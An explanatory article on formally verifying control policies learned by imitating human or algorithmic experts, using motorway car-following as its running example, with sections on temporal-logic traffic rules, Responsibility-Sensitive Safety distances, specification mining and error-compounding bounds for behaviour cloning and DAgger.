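# Can policies learned by imitating human experts be formally verified?

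## What does it mean to verify a policy learned from a human expert?

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert doing a task, then fit a policy to the recording. A policy is a function that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a precise requirement, the specification, for every input or start state in a stated set. It comes from the checking of circuits and safety-critical software. Verifying a learned policy means giving such a proof for a function that nobody wrote by hand, usually a neural network.

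### Learning to follow a car

Following another car on a motorway is about the simplest driving task in which there is still something to prove. *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the situation with four numbers: the gap to the car in front, the speed of each car, and the difference between the two speeds. The action is one number, the acceleration $a$. Over a time step $\Delta T$, the follower's speed goes from $v$ to $v + a\,\Delta T$, its position advances by the average of the old and new speeds times $\Delta T$, and the new gap follows by subtraction. The human data come from highD, which contains drone recordings of motorway traffic near Cologne and covers 147 hours and 110,500 vehicles.

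Behaviour cloning treats the task as curve fitting. Each moment of the recording yields a situation $x_i$ and the acceleration $u_i$ that the driver chose in it. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make a loss small, for instance the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - u_i \right\rVert^2$$

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists squared error among several common losses. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) applies behaviour cloning to the highD drivers with a small network that maps the driving state directly to a control action. The study also fits a network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, because people differ. If half the drivers brake at 2 m/s² in some situation and the other half hold their speed,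 the squared-error optimum is to brake at 1 m/s², which none of them do.

The loss has no term for collisions, and it measures errors only in the recorded situations. A clone that makes small errors drifts into situations that the human drivers rarely encountered, where its errors can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) to address this distribution shift. Training starts with ordinary cloning. The learner then drives, the demonstrator labels every state the learner visited with the action they would have taken there, and the learner is retrained on the old and new data together. After several rounds, the data cover the states the learner visits.

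DAgger needs a demonstrator who can answer new questions, and nobody can ask the drivers recorded in highD what they would have done 12 metres behind a lorry. Even a willing driver finds it unnatural to label accelerations for a car that someone else controls. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes a variant called HG-DAgger, which lets the driver take control whenever the situation looks unsafe and adds the corrections to the training data.

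Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers are pursuing some goal and tries to infer it from their behavior. Many methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(x,u) = w^\top \phi(x,u)$, where the features might measure the time gap to the leader or the harshness of braking. The algorithm looks for weights $w$ under which the human's driving earns at least as much reward over time as any alternative. In practice it alternates between adjusting the weights and finding the best policy for them. The data never determine the weights uniquely. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, setting $w = 0$ gives every policy the same score and therefore fits any demonstrations, so each method has to add a criterion for choosing among rewards.

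Liu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish recorded highD trajectories from generated ones, then derived a reward from the network. Drivers with another car close behind them kept a shorter distance to the car ahead but otherwise drove more cautiously.

### Human and algorithmic demonstrators

The word "expert" can mean a person or an existing controller whose behaviour someone wants to compress into a fast network. Much of the work described by names like "verified imitation" copies a controller rather than a person.

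*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 12 neural network controller benchmarks in that year's ARCH competition, a yearly event in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. None of the 12 descriptions mentions a human demonstrator. A network that steers a simple model car learned from a model predictive controller, an algorithm that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over the next stretch of time; the report calls this algorithm the "demonstrator" or "teacher". A network that controls the attitude of a rigid body learned from a known nonlinear controller. The pendulum and airplane networks were trained by behaviour cloning, but the report doesn't name a demonstrator for either.

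Whether a policy was learned from a human or an algorithm hardly matters for the proof itself. A verification tool works on the weights of the finished network, and the procedure is the same for networks with the same size and inputs. But an algorithmic demonstrator, unlike a human, can answer any query, including queries about states just before a crash, and gives the same answer each time. Its goal and constraints are also written down. In *Safety Meets Speed* (2025), the demonstrator is a model predictive controller with a barrier function, a formula that marks off the safe states. The learned part is an estimate of how good each state is, and the resulting policy is still a controller of the same constrained type. Its safety argument can therefore rely more on the constraint, which the designers wrote, than on how well the imitation went.

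Motorway drivers supply no such formula, and they also react to things that may not be among the policy's inputs. The drivers in highD changed their behaviour when somebody tailgated them, but the four numbers that describe the car-following task include nothing about the car behind. A clone with only those inputs cannot distinguish drivers who are being tailgated from those who are not, so the difference in their behaviour appears as inconsistency in the data.

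### The parts of a proof

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), uses one template for the whole field. The claim to prove is that, from every start state in a set $I$, a neural network controller $\pi$ acting in some environment produces only trajectories that satisfy a specification $\phi$. A proof therefore needs a model of the policy and environment, a specification, and a set of cases in which the claim always holds.

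One of the ARCH benchmarks, a car-following network with five layers of 20 neurons each, shows how much the model, the specification and the set of cases each determine what is proved. The model consists of the network plus equations of motion for two cars, including air drag, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. The specification says that the distance in metres must never fall below $10 + 1.4\,v$, where $v$ is the follower's speed in metres per second. At motorway speed, that is about 52 m. In the cases covered, the follower starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the leader at 32 to 32.2 m/s, with 79 to 100 m between them. The leader then slows down with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s², and the claim covers the next 5 seconds. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved the claim in 3.2 seconds.

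This proof covers infinitely many starting points, which no amount of simulation could do, but it is narrow. Under the benchmark's equations, the leader is still travelling at roughly 23 m/s when the 5 seconds end, and an emergency stop involves braking several times harder than 2 m/s². The proof does not cover a follower who starts 40 m behind or a third car cutting in. The specification is also stricter than much human driving. Liu and colleagues found 1,024 episodes in highD in which one car followed another at a time gap of a second or less, which at 30 m/s means 30 m or less, so a faithful clone of those drivers would eventually break the rule.

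The model needs as much scrutiny as the specification. immrax, another tool in the competition, cannot represent a controller that updates only every tenth of a second, so it treats the network as reacting continuously, and its results strictly apply to a slightly different car. Wan and colleagues note more generally that formal guarantees hold only when the criteria, the state estimates and the assumptions about dynamics fit the task.

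A verifier is sound if everything it declares safe is safe in the model. It is complete if it can also prove every true property and find a counterexample to every false one, meaning a concrete input or trajectory that violates the specification. Soundness is essential, but many tools give up completeness because exact answers can take too much computation. Even for a single output of a network, the problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A sound but incomplete tool computes a set that contains every possible behavior of the system. If the set includes no unsafe behavior, the system is proved safe in the model. Otherwise, the system may have a real fault, or the estimate may be too loose.

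In 2026, CORA returned 14 proofs, 7 refutations and 2 verdicts of "unknown" over 23 problem instances. One of the proofs came only after the team shrank the start set. One "unknown" was for a spacecraft-docking network whose simulated runs looked stable. CORA's estimate of the reachable set, the states the system can get into, grew too large to prove the controller safe, though it may be.

### One step or the whole drive

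A specification can be a one-step property or a closed-loop property. A one-step property concerns a single output of the policy and does not involve the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it by a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal{Y}$. The policy $f$ violates the property exactly when $f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$ for some $x \in \mathcal{X}$. A closed-loop property concerns how the policy and environment interact over time, for instance that the system never reaches a collision from any start state in a given set.

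A policy can satisfy a one-step property at every step and still crash. Suppose the maker of a car-following policy proves that the network brakes at 3 m/s² or harder whenever the distance is under 20 m and the follower is closing in. If the follower is 15 m behind a leader moving at constant speed and is closing at 10 m/s, it must decelerate at about $10^2/(2 \times 15) \approx 3.3$ m/s² to avoid a crash. A network that brakes at exactly 3 m/s² satisfies the property but hits the leader at a relative speed of about 3 m/s.

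A careful engineer would repair the property by making the required braking depend on gap and closing speed. But the engineer would then have to work out the physics by hand, and the safety of the drive would depend on that calculation as well as on the proof about the network. A closed-loop proof includes this calculation.

Tools for verifying one-step properties are more mature than those for multi-step properties. Marzari and colleagues list only three tools that reason over several steps. They also say that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks. This seems slightly overstated, since the ARCH competition's category for neural network controllers is now in its eighth round, though its problems are small.

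### Kinds of assurance

Papers use "verified", "certified" and "guaranteed" for claims of very different strength. The table ranks these claims by how much they establish about the learned policy, and gives each one as a company selling the car-following system might phrase it.

| Kind of assurance | What the company could assert |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop proof | "From any of these speeds and distances, if the leader slows down in this way, our car keeps its distance for the next 5 seconds." |
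| One-step proof | "Whenever distance and closing speed lie in this range, the network commands at least this much braking." |
| Proof about a shield | "Whatever the network commands, a second component overrides any command that would break the distance rule." |
| Statistical guarantee | "We are 99% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 drives like those in our test break the rule." |
| Failed search for counterexamples | "We looked for a crash with this method for this long and found none." |

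Closed-loop proofs exist mostly for small systems. According to the survey by Manganaris and colleagues, methods that compute reachable sets step by step have worked mainly on small simulated problems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, while the most capable robot policies now use transformers and diffusion models. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees in exchange for scale. Quartey (2026) writes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that learned policies in general "provide weak guarantees about what will happen and why".

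Several behaviour-cloning methods add a logical specification to the training loss or use one to steer the policy's output, and some of these run on real robots. Readers can mistake these methods for verification. The specification makes good behaviour more likely, but it doesn't prove anything about the trained network, which still has to be verified.

A shield is a component that replaces the policy's action when that action would break a safety rule. Its place in the ranking is debatable. The safety proof would hold even if the network behind the shield produced random numbers, so it establishes nothing about what the policy learned from its demonstrator. But it may still be more useful to the people in the car than a one-step proof, since a good shield can protect them for a whole drive. Marzari and colleagues report that shields for learned policies have so far worked mainly in small,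 discrete problems. Where the safety formula inside the shield is itself a neural network, someone has to verify that network instead.

A statistical guarantee bounds how often a policy breaks the rule. If it does so in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of drives, the chance of $n$ clean drives in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If this chance is below 1%, observing $n$ clean drives in a row rules out a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ or more with 99% confidence. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this takes 459 drives. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method that searches for control policies and tests them in simulation, sets both its error and its confidence parameter at 1% and requires well over 1,000 consecutive successes. It uses the term "formally verified" loosely to describe the outcome.

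A failure rate of one in a hundred is too high for a car. If each of the 110,500 vehicles in highD had carried such a policy and failed at that rate, the drones would have filmed about 1,100 violations in 147 hours. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 4.6 million drives without a failure. The confidence applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) stresses that conclusions from sampling depend strongly on how well the samples cover real operating conditions. For a policy that copies humans, the natural source of test scenarios is the same traffic that supplied the training data.

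A failed search for counterexamples comes last because a longer search, or falsification attempt, might have found a crash. But one confirmed counterexample permanently refutes a safety claim, and it requires far fewer assumptions about the network than a proof does. For this reason, CORA begins most of its attempts by simulating random runs. It then rechecks any violation by set computation, since simulation has numerical errors. On the behaviour-cloned airplane controller, this took under seven seconds and produced a confirmed flight that leaves the safe set.

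## What is there to prove when the demonstrations took the place of a specification?

Every kind of assurance in that ranking, even a search that finds no crash, requires a rule that defines failure. Engineers often turn to imitation because they don't have one. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used motorway driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver balances a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, keeps away from kerbs and pedestrians, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they didn't believe they could write down how to weigh these aims, which is harder than showing a learner how to drive.

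Leucker (2020) argues in *Formal verification of neural networks?* that machine learning is popular because no formal specification exists, which makes traditional verification a poor fit. He proposes formalising requirements that have so far been informal. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) also concludes that data-driven programs need specified properties, as hand-written ones do.

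"Drive as a good driver would" can't be proved, because a proof compares what a policy does with a set of permitted behaviours, and nobody has defined the set of things a good driver would do. If the demonstrator were an algorithm, an engineer could at least require the network's commands to stay within some tolerance of the algorithm's, but a human demonstrator provides no function to compare with. "Keep a safe distance from the car ahead" is provable once somebody defines "safe" in metres, but it covers only part of good driving, since a car stopped in the middle lane can satisfy it.

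### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events, so researchers write them in temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a drive as a sequence of moments. At each moment, simple statements such as "the car is changing lanes" are true or false. LTL combines these statements with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time: $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on", $\Diamond$ means "at some moment from now on", $\bigcirc$ means "at the next moment", and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until".

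Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote German rules for dual carriageways in this language. Their rule for changing lanes is

$$\Box(\textit{lane-change} \Rightarrow \textit{sd-rear})$$

In words, the rule is that whenever the car is crossing a lane boundary, it has a safe distance to the vehicle behind. Each rule has a premise, which determines when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes the legal behaviour. Exceptions go into the premise. For example, the ban on passing on the right doesn't apply in acceleration lanes or dense traffic.

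Most of the difficulty is in defining the simple statements. The German road traffic regulations (StVO) allow passing on the right in dense traffic but don't define "dense". Esterle and his co-authors settled on eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. The regulations also require a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking. A court had interpreted this as a difference of 10 km/h for trucks, so the researchers used the same number for cars.

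A project described in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handled vagueness differently. The team worked with a car manufacturer and a law firm to formalise 111 StVO rules for motorway driving, each in two versions. One version detects only clear compliance and the other only clear violations, so a borderline drive triggers neither. A proof could use the compliance version, though it would then reject some driving that a court might accept. Companies resolving the vagueness on their own reach different answers, and *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* reports that their vehicles behave differently as a result.

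Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to continuously changing quantities and lets a rule refer to intervals of time. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the German safe-distance rule, which has an exception for drivers whom somebody cuts off. In simplified notation:

$$\Box\big(\textit{ahead} \wedge \neg\,\textit{cut-in}_{[0,\,t_c]} \Rightarrow d - d_{\min} \ge 0\big)$$

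Here $d$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead in the same lane and $d_{\min}$ is the safe distance. The term $\textit{cut-in}_{[0,\,t_c]}$ is true if that vehicle cut in during the last $t_c$ seconds, so the driver behind has $t_c$ seconds to restore the gap.

STL also gives a number for how well a drive satisfies a rule, which Manganaris and colleagues call the robustness. For a rule that must always hold, robustness is the smallest margin at any point in the drive. The ARCH car-following benchmark requires a gap of 52 m at 30 m/s. If a car's gap shrinks to 45 m at that speed, the drive's robustness is at most −7 m, even if the gap was large the rest of the time. Huang and colleagues use robustness as a training reward because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't allow for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle.

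Writing the rules down also exposes conflicts between them. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. But where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time (the zipper merge). Esterle and colleagues point out that these rules contradict each other, because the StVO doesn't make the zipper merge an exception to right of way. A driver who isn't let in may not force the merge, and after an accident the two drivers often share the blame. Human drivers settle this with eye contact and a wave. If an engineer gives a verifier both rules as hard requirements, however, there may be merges where no policy can satisfy both.

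*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formalised rules automatically to find such conflicts. Huang and colleagues instead rank their three rules and let a car break a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one. Keeping a safe distance comes first, then obeying the no-overtaking sign, then not driving faster than traffic to the left. The ranking seems sensible, but the engineers chose it themselves.

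### How often people break the rules

Esterle and colleagues checked recorded human driving from two merging areas against their formulas. Drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time in the German scenario and about 4% in the Chinese one. In both, roughly one in four lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. Only about 1% of vehicles in the German scenario and just over 2% in the Chinese one broke the zipper-merging rule.

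These figures depend on the formulas as well as on the drivers. An earlier study had found far fewer safe-distance violations, and Esterle and colleagues attribute the difference to their one-second allowance for reaction time. The recordings come from a dataset that focuses on dense interactions, and the Chinese drivers were not subject to German law. The researchers also used the recordings to find mistakes in their own definitions, reasoning that a rule nearly everyone breaks is probably wrong. That is a sensible way to debug a formula, but it means that human behaviour had already influenced the standard they used to measure that behaviour.

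*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) examines a much larger collection, the Waymo Open Motion dataset, with more than 100,000 segments of 20 seconds from six American cities. It scores drivers against the three-second rule that American drivers learn as good practice. Each driver's score is the distance to the car ahead divided by the distance the driver would cover in three seconds, capped at 1. The average was 0.867. Slightly more than half the drivers kept the full gap throughout, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75. For speed limits, the average was 0.967, with strict compliance in more than 60% of cases. Some of the worst distance scores came from errors in the data, such as overlapping vehicle detections.

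Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, compared four other datasets on a different measure and found much lower rates. They counted road users who would hit something within two seconds if everyone kept their current speed and acceleration. The share was 0.42% in the training part of Argoverse 2, 0.05% in Lyft's, and almost zero in nuPlan and DeepUrban. This measure misses plain tailgating, since two cars travelling at 30 m/s with five metres between them are not on course to collide. Noise is a problem here too, since some vehicles in the Lyft data appear to travel at almost 100 m/s. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering such data for noise and bad driving before training on it.

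Speeding is easier to measure. Britain's Department for Transport (2025) found that in 2024, 44% of cars exceeded the limit on motorways, 43% on 30 mph roads and 9% on single carriageways with the national speed limit. These figures come from places where traffic flows freely, which *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* defines as those without junctions, sharp bends, speed cameras or anything else that might hold drivers back.

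For a perfect clone of such drivers, many counterexamples to the written law would simply be ordinary human driving. (A later section covers the mistakes that researchers have found in trained policies.)

### How many metres are safe?

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, accept that specifying a learned component may be impossible. It is unclear, for instance, how to formally define a human being in a camera image. They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, and think it should be straightforward to require a minimum distance from any object while the car is moving.

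No car can guarantee on its own that it will never be in a collision, because it can't stop the cars around it from driving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, remark that avoiding every such situation would mean staying in the car park. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires only that a car never cause an accident. It is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted a rule they could prove things about because test driving would take too long. Showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

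For a car following another in the same lane, RSS considers the worst case. The leader brakes as hard as it ever will, at $b_f$. The follower keeps accelerating at up to $a$ for a response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_r$ or harder until it stops. With follower speed $v_r$ and leader speed $v_f$, the distance needed is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

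The first two terms of the sum give the distance the follower covers while reacting. The next adds the follower's braking distance, and the last subtracts the leader's. A negative result counts as zero.

Take both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and follower braking of 4 m/s². The follower covers 31 m while reacting and another 128 m while braking from 32 m/s, or 159 m in total. The leader's stopping distance depends on how hard it may brake:

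| Hardest braking assumed for the leader | Leader's stopping distance | Distance required | Is a two-second gap (60 m) enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 112.5 m | 46.5 m | Yes |
| 8 m/s² | 56.25 m | about 103 m | No |
| Unlimited | 0 m | 159 m | No |

A two-second gap is therefore safe only if the leader never brakes harder than about 4.5 m/s². The required gap depends just as much on the follower's braking, and it shrinks from 103 m to 39 m if the follower is also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s².

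The proof that this distance works is by induction over time. A car starts at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car must respond as the definition assumes, by braking at $b_r$ or harder once the response time is over. The choice of $d_{\min}$ ensures that the car then either regains a safe distance or stops without hitting the leader, and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the model, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that on roads with several lanes, RSS considers a situation dangerous only when the distances along the road and to the side are both too short, so a car alongside in the next lane is not a danger in itself.

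If the leader brakes harder than $b_f$, the induction fails. The follower can't determine how hard the leader can brake, and assuming the worst case would slow traffic to a crawl. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors therefore want regulators to set the parameters. The single-lane argument also assumes that nothing else interferes with the two cars, a restriction that *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) calls "no comet".

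*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) adds that the formula needs correct measurements of both cars and the road, and that a change in conditions can make a situation unsafe even though everyone followed the rules. Suppose the follower reaches an icy patch where it can brake at only 2 m/s², while the leader is already back on dry road. The required distance rises from 103 m to 231 m, and the follower has no time to fall back the extra distance.

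### Rules mined from demonstrations

When a specification is hard to write, an algorithm may be able to extract one from the demonstrations. This approach, called specification mining, takes a set of recorded behaviours and produces a formula, often in LTL or STL, that the behaviours satisfy.

Every demonstration satisfies the rule "do anything", so a method that infers rules from demonstrations needs a criterion for choosing a more restrictive formula. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) looks for the formula that is most probable given the demonstrations. It also describes an earlier approach, which compares how often an optimal agent would break a candidate rule with how often a random agent would.

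What a method can infer from demonstrations depends on its assumptions about the demonstrator's competence. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) explains why. Suppose a person guides a robot arm the long way round an empty corner of a table. If the person always takes the shortest permitted route, the detour shows that the corner is off limits. But if the person may take a longer route than necessary, the detour could be a habit, and the data alone isn't enough to tell whether avoiding the corner is a rule or a preference.

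Mined rules describe what people did, including what they did wrong. A rule miner might search the highD recordings for the largest $k$ such that drivers always keep a time gap of at least $k$ seconds. The recordings include over a thousand episodes with a gap of a second or less, so $k$ can't exceed 1, and the driver who followed most closely determines its exact value. The miner could ignore the 8% of moments with the shortest gaps, but then somebody would have to decide that 8% is the right share of human driving to call wrong, which requires the standard that the miner was supposed to supply.

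The same thing can happen to the parameters of a rule that people wrote. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, infers its RSS braking limits from recorded trajectories and lists reduced over-conservatism as one benefit. This makes sense for prediction, which aims to match what drivers do, but it would be risky in a safety specification. If the recorded lead vehicles never happened to brake harder than 4 m/s², the required gap in the worked example would fall from 103 m to 46.5 m, and many tailgaters would become compliant without changing how they drive.

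Better handling of noise doesn't correct for an expert's bad behavior, because a driver who tailgates still leaves an accurate recording. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026), for example, handles recordings corrupted by sensor faults or lost data. Its method generates a group of variants for each recording, which differ from it in a few entries. It then finds the smallest LTL formula that fits at least one member of every group. On corrupted data, this recovers the true formula more closely than earlier methods.

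Mined rules are still useful. Proving that a clone satisfies a mined rule shows that the clone stays within the range of recorded human behaviour in that respect, which rules out some of the strange actions that networks produce in unfamiliar situations. A person can also read and correct a mined formula, which is hard to do with a network's weights. Seshia and colleagues recommend mining only for "likely" specifications to help test a learned component, and leave the safety requirement for the whole vehicle to people.

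### Writing down only part of the task

Two other methods avoid this circularity by not taking the rules from the demonstrations. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021), people write STL specifications separately, and the method uses them to rank the human demonstrations and infer a reward, so a recording of tailgating counts as a poor example. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), the demonstrator shows a robot arm a movement, then adds an LTL rule that the demonstration left out, such as "avoid this obstacle" or "stay below this speed". Training adjusts the movement to follow the rule while staying close to the original. Both methods provide rules that a verifier could use, though neither proves that the final policy obeys them.

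Such rules are useful even if they cover only part of good driving. A specification that covers only collisions with the car ahead still excludes one of the worst things a policy can do. The demonstrations can supply the rest, including the smoothness and courtesy that nobody knows how to formalise. Specifying only the disasters and learning the rest is probably the best answer to the specification problem, because people agree much more readily about which outcomes are disastrous than about which driving is good. RSS already works this way. Its proof applies to any policy that responds properly to danger, however it chooses its actions the rest of the time.

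A policy can satisfy a partial specification by doing something absurd, such as stopping on the motorway. The StVO also forbids this, so an engineer can add the rule. But the new rule conflicts with the safe-distance rule when the car reaches the end of a traffic jam, so it needs an exception or a lower priority.

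## Does close imitation of a safe expert guarantee safe behaviour?

A policy can break a partial safety rule, such as keeping a safe distance, even if it was trained to imitate a demonstrator that always obeys the rule. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, tested this on a simulated racing car. They counted a violation whenever the car strayed more than 0.55 m from the centre line or pointed more than 90° away from the track's direction. One demonstrator was an optimising controller with a safety filter, which replaces any command it cannot certify as safe with the nearest one it can. This demonstrator committed no violations from 120 starting positions, but networks trained to copy it committed violations in 24 of 360 episodes (6.7%), even though the training used DAgger.

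The usual evidence of close imitation is a small error on recordings held back from training. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned a simulator's autopilot and measured an average steering error of 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is less impressive given that 89% of the data was straight driving and the average steering command was only 0.03. Kieto doesn't count the figure as evidence that the network can drive, because of distribution shift. At 20 commands a second, the network makes 1,200 decisions in a one-minute drive, and each one affects its later inputs.

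### Why the cost can grow with the square of the time

Suppose the policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as "brake", "hold speed" and "accelerate". Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the demonstrator's situations in which the clone chooses a different action. A drive has $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

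The derivation is short. Until the clone makes its first different choice, it is in a situation that the demonstrator could also have reached. The chance that the first departure comes at a given step is therefore at most the error rate at that step, and adding up all the steps gives at most $T\varepsilon$. After the departure, the training error gives no information about what the clone will do. The worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most $T$ in total. Multiplying the two gives

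$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the clone and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* cites problems in which the cost really does grow this way, so only further assumptions can remove the square.

At 20 commands a second, a 50-second drive has 1,000 steps. If the error rate is 0.001 per step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The bound on the extra cost is $1000^2 \times 0.001 = 1000$, which is the cost of failing at every step, so the bound doesn't exclude any outcome. Reducing it to 1 would require an error rate of one in a million.

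The intermediate result $T\varepsilon$ is more useful for safety. If the demonstrator never crashes, the clone can crash only after a departure, so its chance of crashing is at most $T\varepsilon$. Keeping this bound below one in a million for the 50-second drive requires an error rate below one in a billion. Establishing such a rate by testing, with 99% confidence, would require the clone to agree with the demonstrator in about 4.6 billion independent situations without exception. That many frames would take more than seven years of driving to collect, and the test would take even longer because consecutive frames aren't independent.

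### What DAgger's linear bound assumes

DAgger gets rid of the square by measuring the error in the situations that the clone itself reaches. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the clone's rate of disagreement there. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The proof considers drives in which the clone controls the first few steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the clone errs at that step, so on average it adds at most $u$ times the error rate at that step. Moving the handover from the start of the drive to the end takes $T$ such changes:

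$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

If the demonstrator can undo any mistake at a cost of 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 5 instead of 1,000.

This bound assumes that the demonstrator labels whatever states the clone reaches, and that some policy of the chosen type matches those labels well across all the rounds. It also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex or that the learning method comes with an equivalent guarantee. A linear controller fitted by regularised least squares meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't. Finally, with only a few drives per round, the guarantee in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* requires a number of rounds that grows with $(uT)^2$, which is 25 million in the example, before any constant factors.

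DAgger needs far fewer rounds in practice. In one experiment, a human used a joystick to steer a kart round a floating track in a racing game. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second experiment, a planning algorithm demonstrated how to play Super Mario Bros. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its clone often got stuck right in front of one, in a position that the demonstrations didn't include.

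The most important assumption for safety is that $u$ is small. This holds when the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps. When a wrong action makes a crash unavoidable, $u$ can be almost as large as $T$, and the bound becomes quadratic again. The linear bound is therefore weakest for the errors that a safety proof has to exclude.

### When the action is a number

Counting different actions is the wrong measure for continuous controls such as steering and acceleration, because a clone that brakes at 2.01 m/s² where the driver braked at 2.00 counts as disagreeing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this problem is fundamental. Even from noise-free samples of a well-behaved function, a learner can achieve an arbitrarily small average error and still, in expectation, match the demonstrator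 exactly almost nowhere, which makes $\varepsilon = 1$ and both bounds useless.

Safety depends on the size of the errors and what happens to them afterwards. Suppose an error in each command pushes a car 1 mm to the left, and the car and policy together multiply any existing offset by a fixed factor at each step.

| Factor per step | Offset after 100 steps | Offset after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
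| 0.9 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.05 | 2.6 m | 346 m |

The error per command is the same in every row. The factor depends on how the learned policy and the car respond to each other, which the training error doesn't measure.

Simchowitz and his co-authors prove that a benign system and a steady demonstrator aren't enough to stay in the first row. In their tasks, the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out exponentially both when the system runs without control and when the demonstrator controls it. They consider any learning method that returns a smooth policy without memory, whose noise, if any, is the same in every state. For each such method, there is a task in which the execution error (the error when the policy runs) is at least a constant times $1.05^H$ times the achievable training error, where $H$ is the number of steps. This growth continues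 up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

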